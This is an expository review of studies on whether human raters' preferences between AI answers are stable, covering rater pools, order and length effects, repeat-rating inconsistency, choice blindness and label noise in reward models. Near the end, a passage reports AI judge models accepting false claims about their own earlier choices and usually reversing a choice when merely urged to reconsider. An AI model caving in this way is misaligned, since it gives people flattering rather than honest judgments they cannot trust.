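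Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgments that agreed most, but dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Suppose five raters give a pair +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second answer. The first three average 1.67, so the dataset records the second answer as "better" and leaves out the two judgments that favoured the first.

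The judgments then train a reward model, often with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that this method treats judgments by different people, under different wordings and in different contexts, as interchangeable.

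### Who does the work

Crowd workers do short tasks through online platforms. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people on Prolific made nine comparisons each, including two "golden questions" whose answers the researchers already knew. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk evaluated summaries after passing an English test that resembled the job. Between 5% and 10% of the questions were hidden attention checks, and the researchers rejected any submission that failed them. They paid more than the US federal minimum wage.

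Contracted specialists bring knowledge of a subject. Nvidia's raters needed a relevant degree to judge scientific answers and software engineering experience to judge code. The participants in *JudgmentBench* (2026) included lawyers, some of whom took part through their firms' pro bono programmes for no extra pay. The data company Snorkel AI recruited others and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. For *OSReward* (2026), six computer-science graduate students judged recordings of AI agents operating computers, after trying out the software themselves. They had to write down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled their disagreements.

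Some contractors specialise in rating. For *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used 29 professional raters, all with bachelor's degrees, to judge answers in Chinese. Each rater worked eight hours and completed about 40 comparisons of three answers a day, or one every 12 minutes. Two people judged each prompt independently and discussed any differences. Other teams then rechecked samples of the work.

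Users also rate answers to their own questions. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), companies show users two answers, ask which they prefer, and use their choices to train the next reward model. Users choose without training, while trying to get something else done.

The trained raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers, and each judgment cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 40 words in ten seconds. That may be enough to spot an answer in the wrong language, but not to compare two pages of advice.

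By contrast, raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes, to choose between two answers. The questions were deliberately hard and the answers long. Asking raters to also highlight passages and explain what they liked or disliked added only 36 seconds, probably because they had already put most of their effort into reading and comparing the answers.

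### Where raters stand on the three moderators

None of these sources measured experience, familiarity and stakes together, so some entries in the table are inferences from how the work is organised.

| | Crowd worker | Contracted specialist | User with their own question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Often only a few comparisons per project | From a few to thousands a year | Much use of chatbots, but only occasional comparisons |
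| Familiarity | Knows the subject only by chance | Knows the subject well, if the prompt is in their field | Knows what they wanted, but often not the subject |
| Stakes | Pay, and the risk of rejection | Pay and professional reputation | The answer may matter a great deal, but the vote doesn't |
| Feedback | Hidden checks, mostly on clear-cut pairs | Reviews and discussion with colleagues | Sometimes, if they act on the answer |
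| Uses the answer? | No | No | Yes |

Raters get little useful feedback because their comparisons have no ground-truth labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that this makes the usual ways of checking data hard to apply. Golden questions get round the problem by using pairs where the answer is obvious. For the Prolific study, the researchers picked pairs on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. A rater who passes can recognise a plainly better answer, but the check doesn't show whether she would judge a close pair the same way tomorrow. Obvious pairs may not teach her much either. In Hoeffler and Ariely's noise experiment, students who made easy choices were the most confident, but their later choices were not detectably more consistent.

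Paid raters have something to lose, but the risk depends on whether they agree with a check or a colleague, not on the quality of the answer. A worker who fears having her work rejected may therefore try to guess which answer other people would pick. Higher pay would strengthen that motive. In Nairobi, even stakes of a month's income did little to remove most errors.

The consequences of a rater's poor judgment fall on other people, and each judgment can have a wide influence. For example, Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on human judgments and used it to filter comparisons made by the AI model GPT-4o. The finished dataset contained about 332,000 comparisons by GPT-4o and 38,000 by people.

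Users can follow either answer regardless of their vote, even though they seem to have the most at stake because they wanted an answer for a reason. A woman who asks how to remove a wine stain can read both answers and use the one she likes, whichever she votes for. She loses nothing by voting for the worse one, much as some ticket owners in Isoni and colleagues' mixed markets lost nothing by giving wrong valuations. She may also find out that the method ruined her carpet, but only after she has voted.

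### Reasons to expect improvised judgments

Raters on large projects may still have little practice. More than 6,400 people worked on Nvidia's dataset. If five people had judged each of its 40,476 pairs, each person would have made about 32 judgments on average, not counting the pairs that Wang and colleagues threw out. Some had surely worked on other projects, but others may have finished before deciding what they were looking for.

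Each prompt is also new. A collector who has traded ticket stubs can recall what she thought of the last one, but a rater may go from a poem to a tax spreadsheet, and what she learned about poems won't help her judge the spreadsheet. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the task can force raters into answers they wouldn't naturally give, and that time pressure encourages snap judgments.

The criteria are often open to dispute. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user writes that he has failed his driving test for the third time. One answer lists common faults and explains how to book again, and the other begins with sympathy. A rater who has never considered which matters more may choose based on a warm opening line or a neat list. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean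 "informative" would be consistent, but she would be measuring something different from raters who interpret the word differently.

CH-Wang and colleagues note that one answer is rarely better than another in every respect. When all four of their raters judged the same 100 items, agreement was moderate (*κ* = 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If each answer won about half the time, two raters would have agreed on roughly three-quarters of the items. Disagreement doesn't show that raters made up their preferences on the spot, because people with settled tastes also disagree. But choosing between answers that are each better in a different way has the same structure as choosing between Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, where the way of asking determined which attribute people gave more weight.

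### Reasons to expect settled judgments

Other raters have a lot of practice. A professional rater in Wen et al. would make about 10,000 three-way comparisons in 250 working days. She also discusses her disagreements with colleagues, so she gets more feedback than a golfer who can't tell that he is missing too many birdie putts.

Comparing answers side by side should help as well. List's dealers and collectors undervalued the larger set of baseball cards only when they couldn't see the smaller one beside it. A rater who sees both answers can likewise notice that one leaves out a step, which she might miss if she read that answer alone. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question about values.

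Many pairs of answers also differ clearly in quality. Nvidia's answers came from 17 models, some much smaller than others, and raters of general, scientific and coding answers most often chose "better" rather than "slightly better". About half of the written justifications, and 62% of those for scientific prompts, contained words associated with correctness. A wrong date or a program that doesn't run is a mistake whatever the rater's taste, like overpaying for electricity. A rater can be reliable on such pairs without having settled preferences about AI answers.

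Familiarity with chatbots has also spread quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. In December 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Many raters must now know what a typical chatbot answer looks like and which habits annoy them. But this probably prepares them for rating less than one might expect, because using a chatbot gives people little practice at weighing two answers against each other. Similarly, a lifetime of shopping didn't make List's novices ready to swap.

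The side-by-side format and the obvious differences between answers are the stronger arguments, but they apply mainly when one answer is clearly worse. When two answers about a sensitive subject are closely matched, the rater can see both and still have no view on which kind is better.

### What carries over from the market studies

Raters don't own or trade the answers they judge, so the endowment effect, the gap between buying and selling prices, and worry about trading itself don't apply to them. The instability that matters for them comes from wording, order and response scale.

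Order is the easiest to study. Add a term *c* to the reward model's formula for any advantage that the first answer has merely because it comes first:

probability of preferring the first answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*(first) − *r*(second) + *c*))

If *c* is 0.2 and the answers are equally good, the first one wins 55% of the time instead of 50%. If the first answer is better by three points, its chance of winning rises only from 95% to 96%. So order matters mostly for close pairs, and an average over many pairs can hide this effect.

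Published averages show little preference for the first or second answer. On Nvidia's scale from −3 to +3, the mean judgment was −0.003, no more than chance would produce. For code it was −0.128, a slight lean towards the first answer that could come from the raters or from stronger models appearing first more often. Wen and colleagues also found no significant position preference among their raters. Developers can vary the order so that any remaining advantage doesn't favour a particular kind of answer.

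Length and wording are harder to deal with than order because they are part of the answer itself. Wen and colleagues' raters tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. Varying the order of the answers doesn't remove this tendency, and a reward model can learn it as though it were a real preference. Wu also cites evidence that small changes in the wording or display of the task shift raters' choices.

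The response scale can create preferences too. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) let 32 trained raters answer "neutral". Some used this option much more than others, and those who used it often when judging helpfulness also tended to do so when judging harmlessness (*r* = 0.73). Only ten people judged both, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Nvidia's raters had no neutral option. A rater inclined to answer "neutral" would have had to pick the shorter answer, and the dataset would show a preference for brevity that came from the guidelines.

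Nvidia's raters also both scored and chose, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did, but the data can't show many preference reversals because the guidelines told raters to make the strength of their preference match the difference between their helpfulness scores. Wen and colleagues' raters likewise had to check their final ranking against their scores and resolve any contradictions. These rules make the data more consistent, but a rater who changes one answer to match another hasn't necessarily worked out what she prefers.

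Something like shaping could also happen among raters, although they see no prices. People who discuss their disagreements may converge on a shared convention, just as Tufano's bidders converged within each market while the markets diverged. Of Nvidia's two contractors, Scale AI had raters who mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's raters, who judged the multilingual prompts, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, and that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would have left smaller differences between the answers.

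Wang and colleagues report high agreement between raters (a weighted *κ* of 0.89), but they attribute it partly to having removed outlying judgments and contested pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues object that such filtering excludes genuinely complex cases. It may also remove many of the pairs on which raters were improvising, so agreement on the remaining pairs is little evidence of how settled the raters' judgments on them were.

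The finding most likely to carry over to AI raters is that people can learn a rule in one setting and use it in another, as List's card traders may have done with mugs. A rater who has learned to prefer the answer that covers every part of the request can apply this rule to requests about poems, tax or code. However, she learns such rules from guidelines and reviewers rather than from her own losses. She has to judge most of the pairs she receives, while traders can avoid the swaps that would teach them something. But she rarely finds out whether the answer she picked helped the person who asked.

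## Tests of how stable AI raters' judgments are

The most direct way to test whether a rater's judgment is stable is to ask for it again. Political scientists have done this with voters for decades. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

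Datasets of AI ratings seldom allow this test because people rarely score the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that come close. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people to chat with language models about subjects they chose and score each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Because they rated prompts, not AI answers, their scores are only indirect evidence about people who rate answers.

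### Similar items, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores.

| Dataset | What people scored | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | AI answers | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
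| PluriHarms | Prompts | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

Both rates include differences that a person with settled views might well make. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In a separate analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues counted raters as consistent if they scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Raters did this 106 times, and all 106 cases are among the 240 counted as inconsistent in the table.

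Similarly, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers. In the others the answers differed at least slightly, so one may have been better. Ghafouri and colleagues also report a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, about 55%, in a pool of roughly 44,000 pairs. Many of those pairs probably come from different models answering the same prompt, and a rater who scores a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is rating them correctly.

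The three PluriHarms pairs in which both prompts make the same request in different words are a cleaner test:

| Request | 15 points apart or less | 16 to 30 points | More than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 89.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 63.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 58.2% | 17.6% | 24.2% |
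| All three | 70.8% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Most people therefore gave equivalent prompts similar scores. Agreement was highest for the harmless question about executives, where the average score was 6 out of 100. Someone who thinks a question is harmless puts the slider near zero both times without much thought.

Even a rater with settled views will give somewhat different scores when she uses a slider twice. Suppose her scores miss her true view of each prompt by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap between two scores then has a standard deviation of 10 × √2 ≈ 14 points, and about 29% of gaps are larger than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues found the same share (12.5% + 16.7%). However, they found that 16.7% of gaps were larger than 30 points, compared with the 3% or so that this error would produce. Imprecise use of the slider could therefore explain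 most of the small gaps but few of the large ones. Carelessness might explain some of the rest, although Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

The wording seems to matter in the reactor pair. The version about "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6 and the one about suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms averaged 64.7, and one person scored them 100 and 0. For the app question, the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), although more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points. Changes like these largely cancel out in an average over many raters, unless most raters shift in the same direction. The reactor prompts may also not be equivalent, because the second could come from an engineer who wants more power. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent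 checks would strengthen their results.

### Forty-four identical answers

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked in PRISM for the clearest contradictions, cases where one person gave different scores to the same answer by the same model to the same prompt. They found 44, with scores 15 to 90 points apart, and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
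| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

They reason that nobody could have a view about a routine greeting that would explain scores of both 10 and 100. But the answer about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so its score may depend on which way the rater sees it.

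The 44 cases can't show how common such contradictions are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for disagreement. To estimate a rate, one would also need to know how often people gave similar scores when they rated an identical answer twice. The cases may not be independent either, because the reply to "Hello" has three scores, which make three contradictory pairs.

The sorting depends on the researchers' judgment of the content, because the scores look much the same in the two largest groups. They differ by an average of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The researchers classified all 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that their groups are meaningful. But they used the type of content to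 sort the cases, so a pattern like this was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that they can't observe what raters were thinking.

The way Kirk and colleagues collected the scores suggests other explanations. At the start of a PRISM conversation, people saw answers from up to four models. A rater might give the same plain greeting 100 next to three clumsy ones and 50 next to a warmer one. Her scores would then depend on the other answers on the screen, but they would not be random.

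In later turns, raters saw two answers from the same model, which could easily give the same short reply twice. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be identical answers that a rater saw side by side, not an answer that she scored again later. If she gave 100 to one of two identical replies to a thank-you message and 50 to the other, she may only have wanted to mark one as her choice. Such cases would be weak evidence about whether her judgments last.

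### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency also biases the data. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

ratio = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ variance expected for a random set of prompts she scored

where variance measures how widely the scores are spread. A ratio near 1 means that her scores within a theme vary as much as they would if the theme made no difference to her. Most people averaged below 1, so their scores had some structure. The half with lower ratios scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all the raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

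A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a rater is inconsistent, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who scores a question about privacy law differently from a request to stalk somebody will have a higher ratio than one who scores them both 90.

The scale's upper limit of 100 could also produce part of the correlation. Suppose two raters agree on which prompts are worse and by how much, but the stricter one wants to score every prompt 40 points higher. The lenient rater scores five prompts about weapons 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The strict rater can't go above 100, so gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 250 for the lenient rater and 80 for the strict one.

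The ratio divides by each person's overall variance, which corrects for some of this, but not all of it if most themes are harmful. Suppose there are four themes like this and one mild theme, which the lenient rater scores 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20 and the strict rater scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The average ratio is then 0.32 for the lenient rater and 0.20 for the strict one, so the strict rater looks more consistent although both are perfectly consistent. If there were as many mild themes as harmful ones, the bottom of the scale would squeeze the lenient rater's scores as much as the top squeezes the strict rater's, and the difference would disappear.

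PluriHarms seems to lean towards harmful prompts. Of the 14 prompts in the seven pairs, nine had an average score above 50. The ceiling may therefore explain some of the correlation, though it is hard to tell how much. Repeating the analysis with prompts that most people score near the middle would help answer that.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could leave out inconsistent raters or give them less weight. They report that removing such raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulations with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the ratio partly measures strictness, removing people with high ratios would make the verdicts stricter without making them more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown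 whether such filtering improves reward models.

### Which raters are inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict people's ratios from their characteristics. Their model for 97 PluriHarms raters included age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxicity and three psychological measures. None had more than a small effect. They concluded that developers can't screen out inconsistent people in advance.

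We can learn little from this finding about experience, familiarity or stakes, because the model did not include how much rating people had done, how well they knew the subject or what they stood to gain. Education is the closest substitute for knowledge of the subject, but someone with a degree in history may know nothing about reactors.

Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation, and lasting differences between people for about a tenth. The rest, more than a third, was random or specific to particular combinations of person and theme. Any effect of familiarity would probably appear in this last part. A nurse might judge medical prompts steadily and computer-security prompts erratically, while a programmer did the opposite. Their averages would look the same, so a model that estimates only each person's overall reliability would miss the pattern.

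### Defending an answer one rejected

Wu tested raters' judgments by showing them an answer they had rejected and telling them they had chosen it. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch.

Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After half of their choices, a new page showed them only the answer they had picked and asked them to write down why it was better. In four of these cases per person, the page instead showed the other answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," for a total of 200 swaps.

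Raters pointed out the swap only 18 times, so 91% of swaps went unreported. Wu then used language models to work out which answer each written reason referred to.

| What the written reason referred to | Swaps |
|---|---|
| The rater said that this was not her choice | 18 (9.0%) |
| The answer she had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| The answer on the page | 42 (21.0%) |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 (35.5%) |

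One rater first chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, the rater praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The 91% includes people who noticed the swap but didn't mention it. Eleven of the 50 reported at least one swap at the time, and nine more described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Prolific workers need good approval ratings to get work, and Wu only admitted people with a rating of at least 95%. They may prefer writing a plausible reason to arguing with the person paying them. Higher stakes could therefore make people less likely to report a swap, without changing whether they notice it.

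### Does failing to notice mean having no preference?

A person can have a real preference and still miss the swap. Suppose a man picks one of two similar paragraphs because it is clearer, and is then shown the other one labelled as his choice. He may trust the label and not read the paragraph again. Missing the swap would show that he doesn't remember the text well, but he might still pick the clearer paragraph if he saw both again.

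The 69 reasons that referred to the original choice support this interpretation. The raters who gave them had apparently kept some memory of what they liked, even though they didn't object to the page. The 42 raters who found merits in the substituted answer are better evidence that preferences are constructed, because they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

The pairs also seem to have been difficult. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If the two answers seemed about equally good, either could be easy to defend. So the results probably apply more to close pairs than to pairs with an obvious winner.

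Wu cites other evidence that swaps can change what people want. When experimenters misled people about which face they had preferred, the false preference carried over into later choices. Reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. A person with a firm preference should not adopt the opposite one so easily. But these studies concerned faces and politics, and Wu did not ask raters to choose between the same answers again, which would have shown directly whether they still held their original preference.

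It is tempting to line up these studies by familiarity. According to Wu, 87% of swaps went unnoticed for faces and 67% for moral attitudes, compared with 91% for AI answers. People presumably know their own moral views better than a stranger's face or a paragraph they have just read, so familiarity seems to make people harder to fool. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- The three kinds of task are too different to compare. People can take in a face at a glance, but they have to read a paragraph.
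- The studies may not have counted the same thing as noticing. Wu counted only explicit objections in the written reason. If people who described the trick later had also counted, the rate of awareness would have been higher.
- The difference between 91% and 87% may be due to chance, since Wu's figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. For moral and political attitudes, Wu also gives a range of 33–50% detected, so between 50% and 67% went unnoticed.
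- Moral views are more important to people as well as more familiar, so either could explain why they notice more swaps.

A fairer test would use one procedure and vary only how well people know the subject. For example, lawyers and cooks could each judge answers about both contracts and recipes.

### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Choice blindness does not damage training data directly, because no developer mistakenly shows raters the answer they rejected and then records it as their choice. But it raises the possibility that raters could easily have chosen the other answer in many recorded comparisons. Wu therefore measured what happens to a reward model when some of its labels are wrong.

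Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF after swapping the better and worse answer in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. The models had either 86 million or 2 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Wu measured the average margin by which a model scored the better answer above the worse one, and its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gave the better answer the higher score.

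The average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy started at about 67% and fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. It dropped to chance only with 50% swapped, when the labels carried no information.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why the margin and accuracy behave so differently. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *P*, and a share *s* of labels is swapped at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

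(1 − *s*)*P* + *s*(1 − *P*)

If *P* is 90%, the formula gives A a lead of 2.2 points. With 10% of labels swapped, 82% of them favour A and its lead falls to about 1.5 points. With 30% swapped, 66% favour A and its lead is about 0.7 points. The lead shrinks quickly, but A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it hardly changes.

A model can lose half of its margin without losing half of its information, because if every lead shrank by the same proportion, the model would still rank answers in the same order. In Wu's experiment, however, the order did change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the original model about which answer was better in 11% of test pairs, and with 30% swapped, in 20%. Retraining alone might have caused some of these changes.

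Wu also tested whether the damage would affect the answers people receive. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward models picked the best from increasingly large sets of them. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selected answers improved. With half the labels swapped, the selected answers were no better than ones chosen at random. Yet every reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as the sets grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu measured the answers' real quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test didn't show whether people would have noticed the difference.

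The errors did most damage when concentrated in close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the models lost nearly all of their signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is worrying because raters are probably least settled on close pairs. But a rater with no preference doesn't reverse every close pair. She picks each answer about half the time, which is correct for a true tie. Wu's test therefore probably overstates the harm from indecision. It is closer to what would happen if something irrelevant, such as length, pushed raters towards the worse answer in every close pair.

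Answer length became more important as the labels got worse. Its correlation with an answer's score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. When the labels were useless, the models still tended to rank answers by length.

All of these percentages are on top of the errors already in the data. In 2022, the creators of HH-RLHF found that researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of pairs. Wu estimates that this implies 10–15% noise. A simple model gives a higher figure. If every pair had a correct answer and each person independently got it wrong with probability *e*, they would agree with probability

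(1 − *e*)² + *e*²

which equals 63% when *e* is about 25%. But on many pairs people may disagree because they want different things, and then neither is wrong.

Developers could try to avoid raters with unstable preferences by using language models as judges. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers, telling each model that it had chosen the answer it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but perhaps only because they could look up their earlier choice in the conversation. When one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, had to choose without giving a reason, the share of false claims it accepted rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

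### The same people two years later

In September 2025, nearly two years after the original PRISM study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 of the original participants about their use of AI and had them compare four new models. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who called themselves very familiar with them from 25.3% to 49.4%.

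In 2023, each participant wrote a short description of how an AI model should behave. When Kirk and colleagues later showed participants their own descriptions, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made changes, but most were small. This suggests that people's general ideas about AI can stay largely the same even after a large increase in experience.

However, this test is easy to pass. People only had to agree with a statement labelled as their own, and Wu's experiment shows how readily people can accept a view attributed to them. The result would be more convincing if they had written a new description first, or if some had received a stranger's description without knowing it. Someone can also keep the same principle for years, such as "be honest and concise", and still be unsure which of two answers follows it better.

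In the same study, people talked to all four models at once, then ranked them and scored each from 0 to 100 within a few minutes. They gave their top-ranked model their highest score 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% if they had answered at random.

This resembles a preference reversal, but small slips with the slider are a simpler possible explanation. If a person thinks two models are about equally good, a slip can put either one ahead. The models' average scores were within 10 points of each other, so many comparisons were probably close. Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out random slips because nearly all of their reversals went in the same direction. The 68.8% figure doesn't show whether scoring favours one kind of answer and ranking another.

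The model people scored highest was also the one they said they would pay most for in a weekly subscription 72.3% of the time. Measures of behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first or how much they wrote, agreed with their stated preferences only about 30–39% of the time. Nobody had to pay for a subscription, and Kirk and colleagues recommend that future studies attach real consequences to people's choices.

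Raters' inconsistency also limits how well anyone else can predict their judgments. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each participant using their 2023 profile. Given the same conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time. This is well below the raters' self-consistency of 68.8%, so their inconsistency accounts for only part of GPT-4o's errors.

### Testing experience, familiarity and stakes directly

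None of these studies assigned raters' experience, knowledge or pay at random. Wu's raters all did the same task on similar terms. The people in PRISM-X became more experienced with chatbots, but they chose how much to use them. Comparing the heaviest users with the rest would therefore have the same selection problem as List's first surveys of card collectors.

Comparing experts with crowd workers would not solve the problem, because the two groups differ in knowledge, pay and professional reputation all at once.

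In a better experiment, researchers would recruit people from one pool and randomly assign some of them several hundred practice comparisons. Everyone would then judge the same close pairs of answers twice, a week or two apart, with the answers in a different order the second time. Researchers could also vary pay randomly, and vary knowledge by giving each person some pairs in her own field and some outside it.

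Repeating some questions would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this is too few to compare individuals. If a rater gives the same verdict on 16 of 20 repeated pairs, her true rate of repeating a verdict could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Averages over hundreds of raters would be much more precise.

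Even if practice made raters clearly more consistent when they judge the same answers again, researchers would not know whether the raters had discovered what they want from an answer or had picked up a rule from their training. To find out, researchers could borrow Tufano's method by training two groups with different example verdicts, neither clearly right, and checking whether the groups' judgments drift apart as his markets did.
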